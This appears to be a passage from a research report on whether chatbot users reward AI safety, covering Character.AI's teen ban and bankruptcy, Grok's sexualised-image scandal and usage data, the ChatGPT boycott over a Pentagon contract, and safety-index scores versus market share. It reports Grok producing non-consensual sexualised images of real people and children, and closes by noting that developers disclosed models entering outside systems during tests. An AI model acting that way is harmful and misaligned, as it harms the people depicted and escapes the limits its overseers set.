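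Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, depended almost entirely on this kind of appeal. Several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company made this change under pressure from courts and regulators, and there is no sign that customers had demanded it.

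The public figures are too poor to show how many users left Character.AI after the ban. Estimates put its monthly users at about 28 million in mid-2024 and 20 million in early 2025, so it was already shrinking before the ban. In October 2026, *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Information, still gave a figure of more than 20 million, which could mean that the ban had little effect or that the number was old. It is also unclear how much of the audience the ban affected. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18, but many of those accounts may have been inactive, and children can lie about their age.

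Revenue growth does not prove that less safe behaviour attracts users either. Character.AI's advertising income rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over 13 months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), but a company can raise its advertising income by showing more advertisements to fewer people.

### What unsafe appeal costs

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) thought that nobody who had followed the company would be surprised.

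But Character.AI might have failed even without the lawsuits. 杨 reports that only about 139,000 people subscribed, fewer than one user in a hundred, although users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service. Computing cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026. If the service really had 20 million monthly users, that is about 35 cents per user each month, while advertising brought in about 12 cents. Each extra hour of chat uses more computing power, so a company can lose money on a chatbot that people cannot stop using. This gives developers some commercial reason not to maximise the time users spend, particularly on free plans.

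The lawsuits did make the company hard to sell. According to 杨, none of 28 potential buyers wanted to take over the whole business. Its leading engineers had also left, first for Google and later for Disney, which would have put buyers off too.

OpenAI withdrew an update, suffered some embarrassment and faced lawsuits over users' deaths, but ChatGPT has so far remained the most popular chatbot. Lawsuits can change a developer's choice of model only if the expected payments exceed the gain. Suppose a flattering version of a chatbot earns $1 more per user and seriously harms one user in 10,000. It is profitable unless each harmed user costs the developer more than $10,000 on average. If only one harmed user in a hundred wins compensation, the average award would have to exceed $1 million. The extra revenue also arrives at once, while a court case can take years, so a company short of money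 may choose the flattering version even when it expects to pay later.

### When refusing more makes nobody safer

Users sometimes prefer the less cautious product for good reasons. A chatbot that refuses to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or adds a lecture to a harmless answer, is worse for its users and protects nobody. Safety training can accidentally cause such overcaution, as it did in Guan and colleagues' experiments. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT, and competition that encourages such fixes is good for users.

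Users cannot tell a better filter from a weaker one. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter blocks 90 of these along with 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking the harmless requests annoys users without preventing any harm. The developer could reduce these unnecessary refusals to 1,000 by training a more accurate filter that still blocks 90 dangerous requests, or by loosening the existing one so that it blocks only 60. Ordinary users would notice the same improvement either way, and loosening the filter is cheaper. A developer that loses customers over refusals therefore has a good reason to reduce them, but may do so in the way that lets 30 more dangerous requests through.

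## Grok's users before and after the sexualised-image scandal

In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce millions of sexualised images, many of real people who had not consented. Grok's share of American chatbot users rose that month. This episode is closer to a test of whether users leave over safety than DeepSeek's decline was, because the failure was sudden and visible. But the failure could also have attracted users, because some wanted images that a better safeguard would have blocked.

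Grok's number of users did not fall in the first two months of the scandal. About half of January's rise looks like growth that was already under way, and it is unclear how much of the rest came from the image tool and how much from the news about it. Heavier losses began in March, probably more because of stronger rivals than because of the scandal.

### From image editing to investigations

xAI launched Grok in 2023 and built it into X, Musk's social network, in December 2024. Users of X can now call on it publicly in their conversations. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many people used it to sexualise pictures of women, and some used it on pictures of children. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that someone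 who wanted such an image once had to find a tool, supply a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X a single public request did all of this.

There are two main estimates of the scandal's scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 9 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center classified 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the center's estimate for images of children as 23,000. Each sampled image represents 230 images, so that estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that at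 least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women.

On 9 January X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it added technical restrictions meant to stop people from editing others into revealing clothing, but the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images afterwards. Reuters found in February that Grok's account on X had stopped producing them but that the chatbot still did so when prompted (*Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash*, Reuters, 2026).

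Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the EU's Digital Services Act. In April, inquiries were still under way in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, according to The Jerusalem Post. That month Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries. It also reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

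### What the usage figures count

Reuters, citing Apptopia, reported that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Apptopia's own brief has the share rising from 12% to 15.2%. The two sets of figures almost certainly come from the same data, but Reuters seems to have counted only the three largest apps. Reuters' January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, while Apptopia's add up to 85.7% because smaller apps have the rest. Dividing Apptopia's 15.2% by 85.7% gives 17.7%, and the same calculation reproduces Reuters' figures for ChatGPT and Gemini. Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month on either measure.

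The best-known figures for the later fall come from a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Georgia Wells, which Low (2026) reposted in *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini*. The article cites AppMagic for downloads and a Recon Analytics survey for payment. Similarweb's estimates of app and website use appear in Aigazine, in Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) and in The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Sensor Tower's worldwide market shares come from IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Social Media Today took its figure for Grok users from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing.

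| Source | Measure | Country | 2025 | January 2026 | After January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apptopia** | Share of daily app users | US | 1.6% (January), 8% (September), 12% (December) | 15.2% | 15.3% (February), 13.5% (March), 10.6% (May), 8.7% (June) |
| **Apptopia, in Reuters** | Share among the three largest apps | US | 1.9% (January), 14% (December) | 17.8% | – |
| **AppMagic, in Low** | Downloads per month | Worldwide | – | More than 20 million | 8.3 million (April) |
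| **Similarweb, in Aigazine** | Downloads per month | Worldwide | 11 million (December) | 16 million | – |
| **Similarweb, in Aigazine** | Monthly app users | Worldwide | 47 million (December) | 60 million | – |
| **Similarweb, in Aaj News** | Daily app users, and rank | Worldwide | – | Second | 13.9 million (March), 12.2 million and fifth (April) |
| **Similarweb, in Aigazine and Aaj News** | Website visits per day | Worldwide | 8.7 million (December) | 10.1 million | 10.5 million (March), 9.3 million (April) |
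| **Similarweb, in The Decoder** | Share of AI web traffic | Worldwide | – | – | 3.4% (February) |
| **Sensor Tower, in IT之家** | Share of AI assistant users | Worldwide | – | – | Under 5% (end of May) |
| **SpaceX, in Social Media Today** | Monthly Grok users | Worldwide | – | – | 117 million (March) |
| **Recon Analytics, in Low** | Share of AI users who pay for Grok | US | 0.173% (second quarter) | – | 0.174% (second quarter) |

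The website figures for December and January are monthly totals divided by 31. AppMagic's and Similarweb's estimates of January downloads differ by at least a quarter, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Apptopia's shares for May and June are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because its July brief added Meta AI to the apps it compared. Meta AI was the fourth largest, so its share of users was probably between Grok's 8.7% and Claude's July share of about 16.6%. Without Meta AI, Grok's June share would have been roughly 9.5% to 10.4%, still a third lower than in February.

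App figures also miss much of Grok's use. SpaceX reported almost twice as many monthly users in March as Similarweb estimated for the app in January, probably because SpaceX included people who use Grok inside X. The image scandal took place mainly on X, where people could take part without the app.

### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations for Grok's rise and fall can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

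| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| **The image tool attracted users** | New users start by making images, and fewer arrive once the restrictions work | What January's new users did first, and daily subscriptions to X after 9 January |
| **Publicity attracted users** | Arrivals follow the news coverage, and most of the new users soon leave | How many of January's new users stayed, compared with December's |
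| **Earlier growth continued** | January's rise is about as fast as the rise in autumn | Monthly shares before and after the scandal |
| **Restrictions drove users away** | People who made images leave first, starting in mid-January | Weekly image use, with X and the app counted separately |
| **Better rivals drew users away** | Losses begin when rivals improve, and the people who leave use those rivals | The same people's use of several apps over time |

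Of these data, only the monthly shares are public in useful detail. The companies that run the apps have most of the rest.

### How much of January's growth was new

Grok's share was already growing quickly before the scandal, from 8% in September to 12% in December, or about 1.3 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 13.3% in January and 14.7% in February. If it had instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would have reached 13.7% and 15.7%. The actual shares were 15.2% and 15.3%.

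Grok's share was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points above the trend in January but within the expected range in February. Apptopia's March figures imply that about 11 million Americans opened one of the seven leading chatbot apps on a given day, so the extra share in January was roughly 150,000 to 200,000 people. The scandal may have brought forward growth that would have come a month later, or a temporary influx of users may have hidden a slowdown.

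Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst quoted by Reuters, suspected that Grok's growth came mainly from promotion on X, which puts Grok on its navigation bar and includes it in some paid subscriptions. That promotion began well before January, so it explains the earlier steady rise better than the sudden jump.

*Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's downloads rose from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as news of the images broke. According to Aigazine, Grok's website had 75% more new visitors in January than in December, and they outnumbered returning visitors for the first time since March 2025. Total visits rose only 16%, so unless regular users came less often, many of the newcomers must have visited only a few times, which looks more like curiosity than a new habit.

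### The tool or the publicity?

The image tool and the publicity arrived within days of each other, so timing alone cannot separate their effects on downloads. The restrictions might have helped, because when X put the tool behind a paywall and then limited it, people who wanted sexualised images had a reason to download the Grok app, which still made them. If many had done so, downloads should have stayed high all month. At nearly a million a day, they would have reached about 30 million in January. AppMagic's figure of just over 20 million suggests that the surge faded early, although AppMagic and the source of the daily figures may count downloads differently.

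People also had harmless reasons to want an image editor. An xAI executive said in February that Grok had generated six billion images in 30 days, or about 200 million a day, six times as many as Google had recently reported for its own image tool. During the scandal, Grok posted about 420,000 images a day on X, roughly one five-hundredth of the executive's daily figure. The comparison is inexact because the periods differ and one request can produce several images, but studies of public posts still don't show what most people were doing in the app. The data also don't distinguish people who downloaded Grok to brighten a holiday photo from those who wanted to undress a stranger.

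There is better evidence that sexual content in general kept people using Grok. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal that settings for suggestive and sexualised content spurred engagement. Kantrowitz links such features, including an animated companion, to Grok's weekly users being 82% men. But 78% of Claude's users were also men, and Claude was not known for such features. Sexual content also need not harm third parties. An adult flirting with an invented character is different from someone sexualising a photograph of a colleague, though a developer may find it easier to loosen the limits on both at once.

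Payment could be a stronger test, since from 9 January anyone who wanted to use the image tool through Grok's account on X had to subscribe. Recon found almost no change in the share of American AI users who paid for Grok, which was about 0.174%, compared with more than 6% for ChatGPT. If all 260,000 respondents answered in the same quarter, that share is about 450 people, so the survey could easily miss a 10% rise in subscribers. It also compares spring 2025 with spring 2026, so it would not count anyone who subscribed in January and cancelled in March.

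SpaceX's accounts suggest stronger growth in subscription payments. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $365 million in all of 2025, according to askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. This is consistent with a rush to pay for the image tool, but subscriptions were already growing, and the total includes X subscriptions, which people also buy for other features. Someone who bought an X subscription to use Grok might not tell a survey that they paid for Grok. Daily subscription numbers from around 9 January would be much better evidence than either of these figures.

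### What Grok still produced after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what happened on X after both restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times, and collected two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

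An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the image conversations, compared with 5.3% for the model's flags alone. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving these out reduces the figure to 2.94%. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up just over 6% of the image conversations.

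The difference between this 3% and the 65% from early January does not establish that the restrictions eliminated most of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues warn that their data cannot show a change, because they have no comparable sample from before the restrictions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted sexualised images in general, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. The gap is so large that a real decline still seems likely. Reuters judged in April that the restrictions had slowed the flow of abusive material without stopping it, but how much they slowed it is unknown.

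The study's confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, or 4.2% of those that had asked Grok for any image. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. If the same was true in January, the people who most wanted the tool would have been too few to account for much of the growth in users. But January may have been different, because the tool was free at first and many people were copying what they saw others do. Private use could also differ.

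### Why Grok lost users from March

If the restrictions had driven users away, we would expect losses to begin in late January or February. New downloads in the United States fit this timing, falling every month from February to July. Social Media Today suggests that limiting some functions to paying users reduced interest, but fading news coverage would also have reduced downloads.

Grok's total use did not fall immediately after the restrictions. Apptopia found that daily users in the US still rose in February, and Similarweb found more website visits per day in March than in January. People who wanted sexualised images may have left while others arrived.

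Grok's first clear loss came in March, when Apptopia put its share at 13.5%. The market had grown by 5%, so Grok's share would have slipped to 14.6% even if it had kept all its users from February. The further fall to 13.5% means that it lost about 7% of its daily users. In the same month, Claude's share jumped from about 4% to 10%, and its downloads nearly tripled to 7.4 million.

Similarweb's data show a similar contrast in April, when Grok's daily app users fell by 12.5% worldwide and 15.6% in the US, while Claude's rose from 16 million to 23 million worldwide and Gemini's from 12.4 million to 14.8 million. Rivals' growth explains much of the drop in Grok's rank. Even with the 13.9 million users it had in March, Grok would have ranked behind both Claude and Gemini in April. Grok still had 83.5% more app users than a year earlier.

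Better rivals are therefore the most likely main cause, though the evidence is indirect. Apptopia reported in July that a growing percentage of Grok's users also used Claude and ChatGPT. But trying one of those apps did not reduce the time they spent in Grok on days when they opened it. Rivals may have hurt Grok more by attracting people who would otherwise have started using it.

There were also too few casual users who came in January and lost interest to explain the decline. Apptopia found that most of the users who left Grok were casual, and that about half of casual AI users drop off in any given month. If January brought 200,000 extra people and half of those remaining left each month, only 25,000 would still have been there in April. But Grok's daily users in the US fell by another 28.2% between April and June, a loss of about 300,000 from Similarweb's April figure of 1.1 million,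 so most of those who left must have come at other times.

xAI also had problems unrelated to the images. Half of its 12 co-founders had left by February, and in March Musk said that the company "was not built right first time around" and began to rebuild it. Aaj News mentions product changes and subscription limits as well. Businesses never adopted Grok on the scale of its main rivals, so it had fewer users whose employers gave them a reason to stay.

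Grok recovered slightly in August after xAI released a better model, Grok 4.6, on the 12th. Apptopia found that US downloads rose by 16.6% that month to 1.9 million. Daily users rose by 1.9%, while the rest of the category, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, fell by 3.4%. But the average user spent 13.5% less time in the app. One month is weak evidence, but it suggests that a new model can bring people back without any obvious change in the developer's reputation for safety. xAI's reputation was already poor enough for an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

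### Why the victims barely affect market share

The people in the images could not stop the harm by choosing another chatbot, and many may never have used Grok. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Nearly a quarter seemed to be private individuals, though the AI model that sorted people into public and private roles was right only about half the time. If a woman deletes her account, others can still upload her photograph, and she may find it harder to discover and report the resulting images.

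Even if every victim had left X, its user figures would hardly have changed. If each of the estimated three million images had shown a different X user, and all of those users had left, X would have lost 0.6% of the roughly 520 million users it had in December. The real loss would have been much smaller, because the same people appeared in many images and some had no account. X had 550 million users by March.

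Usage figures do not distinguish abusers from satisfied customers. The nine most active accounts in the Delft sample averaged 34 confirmed cases each in five weeks, so they would look like loyal users in any measure of engagement. Most users have little reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers, and some Grok users would have paid to have one removed.

Other users may have left in protest without lowering the monthly totals, if new arrivals replaced them. Advertisers may also have reacted. X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, equal to more than a fifth of an average quarter's sales in 2025. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and no public evidence shows how much the images contributed.

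X's handling of complaints before the scandal suggests that victims can exert little pressure by themselves. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported nude images to X. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

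## The ChatGPT boycott and whether a reputation for safety wins customers

Most of Grok's users stayed after its image tool harmed other people. A month later, many ChatGPT users left, or said they would, over harm that OpenAI's technology might do to others. OpenAI had agreed to supply the US military just after Anthropic lost its military contract for refusing to drop two restrictions. Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart and kept gaining users until June.

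The boycott probably helped Claude, but Claude was already growing fast. The boycott is also an odd test of whether safety attracts customers, because users were reacting to a company's stance on military work, not to any misuse of ChatGPT or any evaluation showing that Claude was safer.

### The quarrel over military contracts

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he kept two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the surveillance on principle, because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of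 anyone's life. He objected to the weapons mainly because he thought today's models too unreliable, though he said such weapons might one day prove critical for defence. The armed forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wanted that work to continue.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and his defence secretary said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, valued the deal at up to $200 million.

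OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's contract and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the AI from directing weapons by itself only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI responds that its models run on cloud servers with its own filters, so it can check how the military uses them. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof. Customers therefore had no good way to tell which company's arrangement was safer.

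The campaign to quit ChatGPT also began before the contract. According to Geo News (2026), it started in early February over OpenAI's political ties and the use of its technology by US immigration authorities to screen job applicants. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that users also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump fund.

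Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development that same month, and there is no sign that it lost any users as a result. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) count Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and have gradually reversed those bans. People who moved to Claude were rewarding one well-publicised refusal and probably knew little about the rest of Anthropic's record.

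### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the most widely repeated figures, which come from Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days.

The 295% rise in deletions is hard to interpret without the usual number of deletions, which Lee does not give. If 50 million Americans have the app and 10,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means 29,500 extra deletions, or 0.06% of users. If 200,000 of the 50 million delete it on an ordinary day, the same rise means 590,000 extra deletions, or 1.2%.

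Lee's figures for App Store reviews show that a large percentage rise can start from a small number. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the Saturday, doubled on the Sunday and rose by another 480% on the Monday, to just over 5,000. Working backwards gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so the 775% rise was an increase of about 380 reviews.

Counts of people still using ChatGPT are more informative. Its daily app users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Lee also puts US visits to its website 17% below those on 23 February, but that was a Monday, so the weekend may explain part of that fall too. Between Friday and Sunday, Claude's daily users rose by 27% from a much lower base.

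The reaction lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also from Sensor Tower, found that US uninstalls peaked at about three times the average in the week of 9 to 15 March. According to Hale, they were close to normal again by June.

User growth inflates year-over-year increases in ChatGPT uninstalls. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that uninstalls in April were 132% higher than a year earlier, but ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users. If both figures cover the same countries, uninstalls per user rose by only about 30% (2.32/1.78 ≈ 1.30). The increase in uninstalls was larger in March, at 413%. User growth that month was probably between January's 168% and April's 78%, which would mean that uninstalls per user roughly doubled or tripled.

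The organisers' own counts are harder to check. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* repeats their claim that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel a $20 monthly subscription, and notes that nobody had verified it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compares a later count of 2.5 million with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. That would be less than 0.3% of them.

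A boycott that small could still be expensive for OpenAI, because few users pay. There is no evidence that 700,000 subscribers cancelled, but if that many had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, not much less than the most it could earn from the Pentagon contract.

Public anger may have changed the contract more than it changed ChatGPT's usage. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. Futurism reports that Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy".

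### How much of Claude's growth came from the boycott

Apptopia's monthly figures follow Claude through the boycott and well beyond it.

| | Claude's share of US daily app users | Claude's US downloads |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2025** | 1.3% | – |
| **January 2026** | 1.5% | – |
| **February** | About 4% | – |
| **March** | 10% | 7.4 million |
| **April** | 13.1% | – |
| **May** | About 17% | – |
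| **July** | 16.6% | 3.6 million |
| **August** | 14.4% | 3.2 million |

The shares for July and August include Meta AI in the market, while those from January to May do not. Without Meta AI, Claude's share would have been about 20% in July and 17.5% in August.

Claude's share rose by about 2.5 points in February, nearly all of it before the quarrel came to a head. Another 2.5 points would have taken it to 6.5% in March. It actually reached 10%, which leaves 3.5 points, or nearly 400,000 people a day, for the boycott and anything else that was new that month. But February's rise also multiplied Claude's share by about 2.7, and the same growth rate in March would have taken it to almost 11% without a boycott. No app can keep growing that fast for long, so I expect the boycott had some effect. On these figures, it could account for anywhere from none to a little over half of March's gain.

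The main rival explanations for Claude's rise are advertising and better products. Apptopia says Claude had been climbing steadily since late January, and credits its success largely to product improvements and campaigns to get people to install the app. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January, according to Lee. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and in the top ten after them. The advertisements mocked OpenAI for bringing advertising into ChatGPT, which, unlike a military contract, affects users directly. Huang found that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as a year earlier, and OpenAI at least nine times as much. Anthropic had also just released a tool for importing an assistant's memory of its user, which makes switching easier.

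It is also unclear how many of Claude's new users had left ChatGPT. Huang writes that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, but Apptopia found that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. By Apptopia's figures, Claude gained roughly 700,000 daily users in the US in March, while ChatGPT lost about 150,000. Even if all 150,000 had gone to Claude, they would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More than 150,000 people may have left ChatGPT, since new users would have replaced some of them, and Apptopia found that ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% that month.

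Most Claude users were not boycotting anything. The proportion who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May.

Claude kept growing until June, long after the protests had faded. Some people may have tried it because of the publicity and stayed because they liked it. Its heaviest users spent 139 minutes a day in the app in March, up from 98 in February. By August, downloads were 57% below their March high, compared with 28% for the eight leading chatbots together. Claude also had 12.4% fewer daily users than in June, but its share was still well above its March level.

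*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. Anthropic did turn down a powerful customer, and it had far more users six months later. But nobody knows how Claude would have done if Anthropic had signed. Chatbots can gain or lose many users without any scandal. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell from 1.1 million daily US users in March to 181,000 in July, a bigger change than Claude's in March, though nobody had organised a boycott of it.

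### Safety grades beside market shares

If customers generally rewarded safety, we might expect the companies with the best safety practices to have the most users. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's safety scores, which come from a panel of experts, with Apptopia's market-share figures. The 2025 scores are from *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| | Safety score, July 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 | Share of US daily app users, March 2026 | Share, August 2026 | Order by users, August 2026 |
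|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic (Claude)** | 2.64 | 2.66 | 10% | 14.4% | 4 |
| **OpenAI (ChatGPT)** | 2.10 | 2.28 | 38.7% | – | 1 |
| **Google DeepMind (Gemini)** | 1.76 | 2.01 | 25% | 17.2% | 3 |
| **Meta (Meta AI)** | 1.06 | 1.32 | – | 17.7% | 2 |
| **xAI (Grok)** | 1.23 | 0.65 | 13.5% | – | 5 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.37 | F | 1% | – | 6 |

Grok's and DeepSeek's places in the last column rest on figures from earlier months. As before, the March shares leave out Meta AI.

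A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies, and *d* for the difference between a company's two places, it is

*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²)/[*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Anthropic ranks first for safety in 2026 and fourth for users, so its *d* is 3. OpenAI's is 1, Meta's is 2, and the others' are 0. The squares add up to 14, so *r* is 1 − 84/210, or 0.6. That looks like a fairly strong relation between safety and popularity, but ranking six companies at random would give an *r* of 0.6 or higher about one time in eight.

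The result also depends entirely on including xAI and DeepSeek. Without them, the same calculation gives 1 − 84/60, or −0.4, which would suggest that safer companies have fewer users. Those two companies could also have few users for reasons other than safety.

Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause, since companies with more users can spend more on safety, and Google and Meta can promote their chatbots through their other products. The grades also cover much that users never encounter, such as governance and transparency. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

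Changes over time are a little more informative than a single snapshot. Anthropic's score barely moved in a year, so its grade can't explain why Claude's share grew about elevenfold between December and August. Google DeepMind's score improved, yet Gemini's share fell between March and August, even when Meta AI is excluded from the comparison.

Meta AI is the clearest case of a chatbot gaining users without a good safety grade. Meta had a D+, but Meta AI's share rose from 15% in June to 18% in July, and in August it passed Gemini to become the second most used chatbot app in the US. The lead may not mean much, because Apptopia found that Meta AI's users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 for ChatGPT's. Its monthly churn, the proportion of users who stop using the app, had risen to 53% by August. Many people also use Gemini without opening its app, and Apptopia does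 not claim that Meta AI has more users overall.

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its index will put companies' reputations at stake. In the two months after the latest edition came out in early July, Claude, the top-ranked company's chatbot, lost users while Meta AI gained them. The index may still have had an effect, since Claude might have lost even more users without it.

A better test would follow Duong and Scott's study of car-safety awards by comparing companies just above and just below a grade boundary. But there are many car models and only nine AI companies, graded in two editions a year, so collecting enough scores close to a boundary would take a very long time.

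### What business customers want

Businesses have more reason than consumers to care about safety, because they pay for more of the failures. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a million questions a year, and each seriously wrong answer costs the bank $20,000. A model that makes such an error once in 100,000 answers would save the bank $200,000 a year compared with one that makes it once in 50,000. The bank might well choose the safer model even at a higher price.

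For a software company with 100 programmers who cost it $200,000 each, a model that makes them 5% more productive is worth $1 million a year. The company would probably name coding ability as its reason for buying. A survey could therefore show that businesses care a great deal about safety or hardly at all, depending on which businesses it included.

Anthropic had about a third of the business market in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, but its coding tools could explain this as easily as its reputation for safety. Axios links Anthropic's popularity with businesses to several products designed for quick adoption. Grok's weak position among businesses is just as ambiguous, because companies might avoid it over safety or because a rival's model does the work better. Market shares alone can't separate these motives. To separate them, researchers would need buyers to rank safety, coding ability and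 price, preferably for the last contract they signed.

Axios also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The most used model there in February came from the Chinese company MiniMax. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was fifth, and OpenAI's most used model was thirteenth. These developers can compare models easily and are not typical of businesses in general, but Anthropic's strong reputation for safety was evidently not enough to put it first with them.

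The Pentagon, also a large customer, did give safeguards as a reason for its choice, but it wanted fewer of them. In the same week that some consumers moved to Claude because of Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over them and signed with OpenAI. Race models predict this pressure, in which a buyer takes its money to whichever developer accepts its terms. OpenAI, however, maintains that it gave up no safeguard to win the contract. Most of the harm the restrictions were meant to prevent would have fallen on people who were not party to the contract.

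The government could also pressure Anthropic's other customers. The supply-chain designation threatened to stop companies that work with the US government from working with Anthropic, according to *Pathways to AGI*. A defence contractor might then have to give up Claude even if it preferred Anthropic's position.

Anthropic has accepted such losses before. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer with strong sales elsewhere can afford such a loss more easily than a new company with one big client.

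### After the break-ins during tests

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These incidents were safety failures, unlike the dispute over the Pentagon contract, so they should be a better test of how customers respond. But it is impossible to tell from the available usage figures whether anyone left because of the incidents.

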